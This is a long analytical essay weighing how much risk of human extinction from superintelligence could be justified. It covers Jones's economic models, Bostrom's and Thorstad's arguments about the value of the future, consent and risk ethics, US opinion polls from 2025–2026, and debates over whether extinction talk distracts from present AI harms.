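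Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. AI either kills everyone immediately or makes everyone richer, and perhaps also doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in this model.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
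| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, even infinite wealth would justify only a 7.1% risk. On a scale where death is 0 and life at present consumption is 6, life with infinite wealth is 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring people close to 7 anyway, and allowing for that growth, a future without AI is worth 6.5. The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1%.

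Longer lives raise the limit on acceptable risk much more than money does, because their value isn't capped in the same way. As Jones puts it, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". Bostrom's very high limits also come mostly from longer lives, in his case the 1,400 years. At γ = 2 or 3, someone who expects superintelligence to make people rich without helping them live much longer should accept a risk of only a few per cent, so Hubinger's 10% would be too high even in exchange for infinite wealth.

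Nobody knows the right value of γ for gains this large. Jones finds γ = 1 or below unappealing because it implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth. Extra money matters more to someone in a very poor country than to a rich American, so the poorer person could reasonably accept a larger gamble.

In this model, too, the choice is now or never, though Jones acknowledges that delaying may be better while safety research lowers the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* (Houlden, 2024) added the option of pausing. Houlden later found that his code had settled on answers that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. Correcting the code changed the model's recommendation to pausing in some cases.

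### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP to limit the deaths. AI may well be at least as dangerous over the next decade.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). But spending may not remove the whole risk, so Jones's baseline makes three assumptions:

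- The chance of extinction is 1%, and the danger comes after ten years.
- Spending can eliminate at most half of it.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that half.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the risk varied between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1%, or almost $300 billion a year in the United States, in about 65% of the simulations.

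In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With the baseline assumptions about effectiveness, spending isn't worthwhile if the risk over the decade is below about 0.25%. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the risk at 0.12% by 2100, so they would spend nothing in this model.

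The assumptions about effectiveness are the weakest part of Jones's calculation. Nobody has measured how far a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction, and the field might not be able to use hundreds of billions well. The result is still striking because it gives no weight to future generations. Bostrom's calculation also considers only existing people, and the two are compatible, since someone could want superintelligence soon in order to live longer and also want to spend heavily on making its launch safe.

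### The size of the future

Bostrom's earlier work gave much more weight to people who don't exist yet. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, he wrote that reducing existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The argument goes like this:

1. Earth could remain habitable for another billion years and support a billion people at a time. If each lives for a century, that makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives.
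2. Extinction would prevent all of them.
3. A life matters equally whenever somebody lives it.
4. One millionth of one percentage point is 10<sup>−8</sup>, and 10<sup>−8</sup> of 10<sup>16</sup> lives is 100 million lives.

The total would be far larger if people settled other planets. On this view, delay does very little harm. If the future could last a billion years, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

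The main moral disagreement is over the third step. Someone with a person-affecting view can say that people who never exist lose nothing, because there is nobody to be worse off. A defender of Bostrom's argument can answer that the end of humanity this century would still be a terrible loss, even if everyone died painlessly in their sleep. Many people share that intuition but don't think they have a duty to create as many happy people as possible, so neither view fits ordinary opinion very well. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the belief that AI needs a different framework from housing policy, medicine or war back to Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, and rejects the conclusion.

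Even people who care only about humanity's survival shouldn't wait forever, because something else could wipe it out in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against these other dangers, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. For example, suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk of a launch starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year. The best time to launch is then in about 46 years, when the risk has fallen to about 2%. With the same 20% and 5%, the best time under Bostrom's formula for existing people is today.

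Binder concludes from this difference that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a selfish leader would launch at any risk below 40%, and the risk is now 60%, so the leader waits. If someone then publishes a safety technique that halves the risk to 30%, the leader launches.

Counting future people doesn't always lead to more caution. In Jones's model of infinite wealth, at γ = 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would also live longer. But this second result assumes that people must accept the risk now or never get the longer lives. If they could have the same medicine a century later at a much lower risk, future generations would gain far more from the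 wait than they would lose.

### Thorstad's calculation

Thorstad has replied to Bostrom's argument without disputing that future lives matter. Suppose that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and has the value *v* if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4*v*. Humanity could in principle last for millions of centuries, but at that level of risk its expected future is only about four centuries.

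Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which includes this century and the expected value of those that follow. The benefit is therefore

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, and eliminating it entirely is worth only one century. A century contains billions of lives, so that is still a great deal, but it is far less than the value Bostrom argues for.

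Surprisingly, the answer does not depend on *r*. A higher risk leaves more to reduce, but if the risk stays high, humanity is also less likely to survive later centuries, so surviving this one is worth less. For a reduction of fixed size, the benefit is smaller when the risk is higher. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a whole century if the risk is 1% per century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

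The benefit is much larger only if humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and the risk will fall sharply afterwards. The table uses the same model with a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| What happens to the risk | Value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* |
|---|---|
| Stays at 20% per century | *fv* |
| Falls to 1% next century | 20*fv* |
| Falls to 0.1% next century | 200*fv* |
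| Falls to 0.1% after five centuries | About 83*fv* |
| Falls to 0.1% after twenty centuries | About 4*fv* |
| Falls to 1 in 10 million next century | 2,000,000*fv* |

Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives requires humanity to last a billion years on average. For that to happen, the risk of extinction would soon have to fall to about 1 in 10 million per century. If it fell only after twenty centuries, humanity would probably have died out by then.

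Growth in the value of each century helps much less. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the benefit at a constant 20% risk is 5*fv*.

An aligned superintelligence might lower the risk so sharply. Bostrom suggests that it could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. This century would then be unusually important, but the superintelligence would have to remove nearly every threat to humanity, including any from later AI systems, and keep doing so for millions of centuries. Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid but perhaps not from a hostile superintelligence that could follow them.

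Thorstad's calculation doesn't show that the risk will stay high, and a defender of Bostrom's argument doesn't have to be confident that the risk will fall. Even if there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it drops to 1 in 10 million next century, the expected benefit is still about 2,000*fv*, almost all of it from that possibility.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Many people think reasoning has gone wrong when a very unlikely possibility determines the whole decision. If a stranger promises to create 10<sup>30</sup> happy lives in return for a wallet, he is almost certainly lying. But someone who chooses strictly by multiplying probabilities by lives has to hand over the wallet unless the chance that the stranger is honest is absurdly small. By the same reasoning, a project with one chance in 100 million of preventing extinction would be better than saving a million people for certain.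 Philosophers call the willingness to accept all such conclusions "fanaticism".

One way to avoid this is to ignore probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. People routinely do this, but it is hard to turn into a consistent rule. If a company releases 10,000 models and each has just under a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, every release falls below the limit, but together they carry a risk of almost 1%.

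Another way is to put a ceiling on value, as Jones does for consumption. If no future can be worth more than a certain amount, a small enough chance of even the best future can never outweigh a large and certain benefit. But near the ceiling, additional lives would count for very little. If value levelled off at a trillion lives, a civilization that already had a trillion would see little reason to save a billion more.

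A more practical objection is that nobody can tell whether such tiny effects raise or lower the risk. A donor may hope that a grant for safety research lowers it by one in a billion. But the research could also make a selfish leader confident enough to launch, as Binder fears, or help a company build more capable systems faster. If the donor can't say whether the grant raises or lowers the risk, multiplying one in a billion by 10<sup>16</sup> lives gives a large number that is still a guess.

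This objection is much weaker when the probabilities are large. Hubinger's 10% and the AI experts' 3% by 2100 are not tiny, and people routinely buy insurance against less likely events. But a large risk doesn't guarantee a large chance of reducing it. A law that halved a 1% risk of extinction would save, on average, 40 million of the people alive today. One researcher's chance of preventing extinction might be one in a billion, which would save an average of only eight people alive today. Any claim of a larger benefit has to count future people.

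## Consent and the right to impose the risk

Häggström's complaint that Bostrom ignores consent would matter even if everyone agreed about the odds. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would double a patient's life expectancy still needs the patient's consent. Nobody has asked for the consent of the eight billion people who would share the risk from superintelligence, and they have no way to refuse it.

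Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests starting by identifying who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides. One person can have several of these roles, and the next step is to look for ethically problematic combinations. The surgeon's patient has all three roles, and so does the head of an AI company. Most other people would bear the risk of superintelligence and might benefit from it, but they have no say in the decision. The company head's own exposure gives him a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give him the right to endanger others, just as a drunk driver has no right to endanger others because he is also at risk.

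The people who decide also admit that the danger exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. If he is right, his withdrawal would reduce the risk very little. But every company can use the same excuse, and if they all do, the race continues even though each of them might prefer that everyone stopped.

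### Why a ban on all unconsented risk fails

A rule against exposing anyone to a risk without their agreement would forbid driving, since a driver can't ask every pedestrian. It would also forbid lighting a gas stove in a block of flats.

One way to defend the rule is to apply it only to risks above a certain probability. *Risk Ethics* objects that nobody has found a credible way to derive such a limit, and that a limit that ignores benefits is implausible. With a limit of one in a million, the rule would allow someone to play Russian roulette on strangers for fun with a two-million-chamber revolver, but forbid an ambulance driver from taking a two-in-a-million risk to save a life.

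Hansson starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something overrides it. An equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed can override it. Driving roughly qualifies, because pedestrians face some danger from cars but get buses, deliveries and ambulances in return, and the law requires drivers to be licensed, sober and insured.

This condition is stricter than requiring total benefits to exceed total risks. Suppose a factory's fumes endanger a hundred neighbours, and all its customers live abroad. If there are enough customers, the total benefit exceeds the total risk, but the neighbours get nothing in return and so keep their right to object.

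### How AI compares with driving

**Mutual benefit.** Most people endangered by cars also use the roads. The benefits of superintelligence have so far only been promised, and a farmer without an internet connection would face the same risk of extinction as the shareholders of the company building it. This condition could be met if everyone were guaranteed a share of the cures and wealth, but someone would have to make that guarantee binding before the launch.

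**Fair distribution.** Equal danger isn't fair if the rewards are very unequal, so a risk of extinction can be unfair even though, unlike a waste dump in a poor neighbourhood, it would fall on everyone alike. Radiation standards let workers receive higher doses than the public. *Ethical problems in radiation protection* (Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, 2001) criticizes this, even though workers are paid and can, in principle, resign, whereas nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. This is presumably in part because the people there can't easily get away, and nobody could get away from a superintelligence.

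When a driver kills someone, the driver's insurer can compensate the victim's family, but extinction would leave no family, insurer or court. A company could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk, as employers do for dangerous work, but this would cost $8 trillion if each of the world's eight billion people asked for only $1,000. Compensation is still useful for smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack on a hospital.

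Requiring unanimous consent is unworkable, because a single refusal would block AI development. Societies instead decide which shared risks to accept through elections and public hearings. These could give Americans some control over American AI companies, but Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk.

AI development currently does badly on all four, though laws and treaties could improve everything except compensation for the dead. How much this matters depends on the size of the risk. A one-in-a-trillion danger doesn't require everyone's consent, so a critic who thinks extinction from AI is about that unlikely can accept Hansson's principle and still see no problem.

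### Could anyone reasonably object?

Contract theories derive moral principles from an agreement among all members of society. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is wrong if any principle that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Economists usually take a different approach. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, examines what probability of doom a "benevolent social planner" would tolerate in return for faster growth.

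The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose three people in their eighties each expect to live another five years, and a child expects to live another 70. A launch has a 10% chance of killing all four immediately, and otherwise gives each of them three extra years. Each older person's expected remaining life rises from 5 years to 7.2, while the child's falls from 70 to 65.7. The total rises from 85 years to 87.3, so a planner who adds up expected years will launch.

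A contractualist compares people's objections one at a time. The child would lose 4.3 years if the launch went ahead, and no older person would lose more than 2.2 years if it didn't. The child's objection is therefore the strongest, however many older people there are.

If success brought the larger benefit in Bostrom's model, 1,400 years of life for everyone, the child's expected life would rise to 1,260 years. She might still object that she wants humanity to survive, or that nobody should gamble with her life without asking her. Scanlon's test gives no way to decide which of these objections is reasonable, and that is its main weakness here.

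Whether a policy is acceptable also depends on whether people judge it before or after they know how it turned out. Judging afterwards would forbid driving, because someone dying after a car crash has a much stronger complaint than anyone who would have to walk if driving were banned. Judging beforehand allows driving, but it also allows a launch that improves everyone's prospects, even if it then kills them all.

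### Deaths during a delay

People who want to build superintelligence quickly can make the same complaint about consent. If superintelligence could prevent many of the world's 62 million deaths a year, a government that forbids it imposes a risk of death on people who never agreed to wait.

The usual reply is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Disease kills people during a delay, whereas a failed launch would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades. A dying patient may be entitled to try an experimental drug, but not one with a 10% chance of killing everyone else in the city.

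That reply works better for a company that decides to wait than for a government that stops others. A ban actively interferes with people, and those it harms may be owed something. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if society forbids a person with epilepsy to drive because he *might* hurt someone, it should compensate him, for instance by paying for taxis. Similarly, supporters of a ban on superintelligence might owe the sick a large increase in ordinary medical research. That research would come too late for some of them, so the victims of a delay can't be fully compensated either.

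*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a similar tradeoff between faster science and extinction risk. It predicts that many readers who think civilization probably has more than a century of prosperity ahead would not endanger it for better health and higher incomes. This is a guess, not a survey result, and someone with a year to live might answer differently.

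### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting on dangers that scientists haven't confirmed. A well-known weak form is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. Under this form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. For AI, this would support testing and incident reports, and hardly anyone objects to it in principle. But it leaves open how much to spend and when to stop.

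The strong form of the precautionary principle holds that an activity that might cause serious harm must not go ahead until its supporters have shown that it is safe. This would in effect ban superintelligence for now, as Russell's limit would.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the standard objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle, that it forbids every option and so gives no guidance. Launching a superintelligence might kill everyone, but not launching it might leave humanity without a defence against the next engineered virus, and nobody can prove that either choice is safe.

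The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid this problem in 2006 by limiting when the principle applies. He proposed choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only if:

- there are no reliable probabilities;
- people care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable results;
- the threats are realistic ones.

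AI seems to meet the first and third conditions. The second is doubtful, because people who are ill or poor may care a great deal about the gains. Many critics would deny the fourth. Gardiner's version therefore explains why precaution would be reasonable if extinction from AI is a realistic threat, but it can't persuade someone who thinks it isn't.

### What people tell pollsters

Pollsters rarely ask what chance of extinction people would accept. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, comes fairly close. The median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5%. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the very highest priority. The 30% figure doesn't measure the risk people would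 tolerate, because someone can find a risk unacceptable without making it the top priority.

Most polls ask whether AI development should slow down or stop. Four of them state their answer choices fairly clearly: Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a Politico poll reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last two Quinnipiac figures come from Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

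| Source | Date | Sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Sept 29–Oct 5, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Don't develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever: 64%. Develop it as quickly as possible: 5% |
| The Blaze (Politico) | Sept 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pause development: 48%. Continue: 31%. Don't know: 22% |
| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos) | Four days to Sept 20, 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Slowing down would be good: 55%. Bad: 13% |
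| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published Sept 30, 2026 | US adults | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated: 30%. Slow down: 47%. Keep the current pace: 14%. Speed up: 5% |

Support for a halt ranges from 30% to 64%, and much of the difference probably comes from the wording. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate answer, which attracted many people who might otherwise have chosen a pause. The institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, asked only about that kind of AI. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that the pause option in Politico's poll included the statement that AI is already advanced enough. Someone could agree with that without worrying about extinction. In the same poll, support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51% across the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain.

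These opinions may not be held very strongly. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. It found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only about 2% both thought so and named AI as one of their two most important issues. The poll came before the summer's hacks and Coxon's resignation, so that share may have risen since.

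The polls make it hard for a company to claim that the public has tacitly agreed to the current pace of AI development, although they cannot provide the kind of consent that a surgeon needs from a patient.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump, all signed.

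The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, after which companies could have resumed work regardless of what they had learned. The Statement has no time limit, so the ban it asks for could last for decades or be lifted quickly. It also makes public consent a separate condition from safety, so the public could still refuse superintelligence even if every scientist agreed that it was safe.

Neither condition is precise. The Statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, whether a 1% chance of extinction would count as safe, or whose support counts as public buy-in. A majority in the United States could not consent on behalf of people in Nigeria. These gaps are acceptable in a one-sentence declaration, but a law based on it would need to define its terms.

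The ban would cover only superintelligence, and the Statement's introduction welcomes AI tools that could improve health and prosperity. Companies could still develop systems for designing drugs, so fewer people would die because of the delay, though probably some still would.

Public support for superintelligence still looked weak a year later. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters in a new study opposed companies building it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would pause AI development until safeguards were in place and ban superintelligence. More than two-thirds of voters agreed with the proposal in a poll reported by Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

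### Who should set the limit?

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, although they want companies to start experimenting with their own. A threshold determines how much risk some people must accept for the benefit of others, and knowing how to build AI doesn't qualify anyone to decide that. Companies also profit from a lenient threshold. A regulator can consult the public first, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with its safety goals in the 1980s, and can hold every company to the same standard.

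*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable, and that this has let technologists set speculative limits and present them as safety. It revisits the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. In 1969, Starr found that people accept far larger risks from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those that others impose on them. If this holds for AI, a limit that developers would accept for themselves is probably too lenient for everyone else.

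Americans seem to agree that companies shouldn't decide alone. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed development. But Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people also had little confidence in either party to manage AI. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the path of advanced AI, international scientific organizations came first, narrowly ahead of national government agencies.

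Regulators would still depend on experts, many of whom work for the companies or used to. Hansson points out that for people outside a field, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. A regulator could reduce that danger by paying independent researchers to check a company's safety case for mistakes. People in other countries would still have no say over the limit without an international agreement.

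## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think talk of future catastrophe takes attention and resources away from the harm AI does now, an objection Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument. For example, a regulator who spends a year deciding what chance of extinction to allow has less time for biased hiring software and deepfakes. The critics think such talk has distracted the whole public debate about AI in a similar way since 2023.

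Gebru sees extinction talk as a diversion by people with money in AI, and she also questions the credibility of those who praised the technology before warning about it. According to VentureBeat, in 2023 she compared the constant talk of extinction to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't reach it. The comparison holds even if the warnings are sincere, because enough genuine visitors would also block the site.

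*Nature* argued in a June 2023 editorial that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It said the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race each other, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion. Thorstad argued in a 2024 blog post that politicians also benefit, because talking about a distant catastrophe lets them avoid discussing failures to deal with present problems.

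Other critics object only to how much attention extinction gets. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) accepts that the risk of a rogue AI may have grown, but argues that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while existing models already need governing.

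### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate the discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that doesn't exist yet.
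2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms.

**Investment** in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, almost eight times as much as in 2022. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. Swoboda and colleagues add that investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. It could, but most investors were presumably paying for more powerful models and more customers, which would tend to make present harms worse. That is a reason to object to the boom, but it is a separate problem from distraction.

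Executives are prominent among the signatories of the 2023 statement, but academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed it. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy discussions in their fields by playing down risks, so AI executives are probably listened to because they are powerful, whatever they say about extinction. The response to Amodei's essay in September 2026 makes this less convincing. His call for a slower pace drew replies from rival company heads and the president within days, and an essay by him on biased hiring software would be very unlikely to do the same. But he now wants a federal law, so the part of the distraction argument about self-regulation fits him badly.

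**Company framing** is harder to judge. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. As a counterexample, they cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But one case doesn't show how companies usually talk. In Scientific American, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender give an opposing example, the voluntary promises that company heads made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. They call the promises toothless and think they hinted at an apocalypse instead of addressing real threats. Swoboda and colleagues argue more convincingly that frightening people would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people want more of it. The 2026 polls, in which large shares of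 Americans wanted AI development to slow down or stop, support this.

**Legislation** is the easiest of the four to check. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models and signed several about deepfakes. Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues took this as evidence that politicians were still dealing with present harms, but that evidence is now out of date, because California enacted SB 53 a year after the veto and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Both laws are about catastrophic risk, and talk of extinction very probably helped to pass them. To show that such talk is a distraction, a critic would still have to find a measure against present harms that failed because legislators were busy with these laws.

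The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assumes that attention is limited. Richards and colleagues argue that it is, because people and institutions can concentrate on only so much and take cues from each other about what matters. Swoboda and colleagues reply that worry about one danger from AI can also make people notice others. Both can be right in different settings, since alarm can increase total public interest in AI but can't give a committee more time or a research team a larger budget. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some tradeoffs exist. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its money on cleaning up the training data, which may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

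### Testing for distraction

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely these effects were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

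The headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe. The table shows how the headlines affected people's views of *immediate* harms. The capability ratings use a scale of 1 to 5, and the others use a scale of 1 to 10.

| Study | Participants | AI's capability of causing immediate harms | Likelihood of immediate harms | Impact of immediate harms |
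|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 (US) | +0.18 | Not measured | Not measured |
| May 2024 | 3,000 (half US, half UK) | Not measured | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 (US) | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

The only fall is in the May study, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses at once, which makes flukes more likely, so they corrected for this. After the correction, the fall just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). They did not find it in the larger June study, whose result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

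Still, the May and June results differ by more than chance would usually produce, and the studies weren't identical. Participants in May rated one statement about immediate harms, while those in June rated all of them. The article's title is therefore slightly stronger than the results support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say more carefully that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction. They also found that people consider immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even just after reading about extinction.

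The experiments can't settle the whole question. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. A person can also rate every danger 8 out of 10, while editors have to choose which stories fit on a front page.

Swoboda and colleagues get their evidence about institutions mainly from Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance. In December 2023 he looked at policy, Google searches, social media followers and funding. Using a simple statistical model, he estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk lowered searches about copyright by 0.3 standard deviations, but raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's campaign against biased AI, by 0.3. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Grunewald called this weak evidence, because something else could have driven both kinds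 of search.

Grants to two organizations that work on present harms grew. In August 2023, after that spring's alarm about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its previous grant, in 2021. Gebru's institute also received more than before. Grunewald did find one sign that existential risk was crowding out present harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

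Foundations may take longer than a few months to change their priorities, and these grants might have been even larger without the alarm. Neither Grunewald nor Hoes and Gilardi measured how legislators divide their time, or where government research money and young researchers go. Comparing committee hearings or research grants across several countries before and after 2023 would be more informative.

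Evidence from 2025 and 2026 hasn't filled this gap. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention are affected. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts each picked the three risks that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Extinction evidently doesn't dominate these experts' concerns, though the survey can't show what they would have picked if nobody had talked about it.

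Better data might not end the argument, because whether the distraction is bad depends on how large the risks are. A fire alarm distracts students from a lecture, but that is bad only if there is no fire. Grunewald came to think people should argue about the size of the risks instead, since agreeing on that would remove most of the disagreement about distraction.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, makes a similar complaint about the *Nature* editorial, which called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering narratives". He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Nature*'s editors would therefore have needed to be extremely confident that extinction won't happen before dismissing it, and Price doubts that they had the expertise for that. He is right about dismissing the risk, but his principle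 doesn't determine how much attention extinction should get, and a system that is certain to treat thousands of people unfairly this year also deserves attention.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

Some critics make a more specific charge, that AI companies spread warnings of extinction because they profit from them. In one version, the warnings are advertising, because a product that could destroy the world must be very powerful. In the other, the companies want regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, in this case by shutting out their competitors.

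The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* argued in June 2023 that fear gave the leading AI companies an opportunity, because competitors could copy ChatGPT from published research. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account that takes his side, quotes him in August 2026 comparing Amodei's proposed regulator to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks has said that losing control of a superintelligence is a legitimate worry, but that companies exaggerate it without evidence.

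The charge became more prominent in September 2026. The newsletter Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* said Amodei wanted a cartel and that the cost of complying with his rules would shut out smaller companies. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* accepts that the company heads have some sincere concern but also sees two financial motives. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and both were struggling to finance and build data centres, so a general slowdown would suit them.

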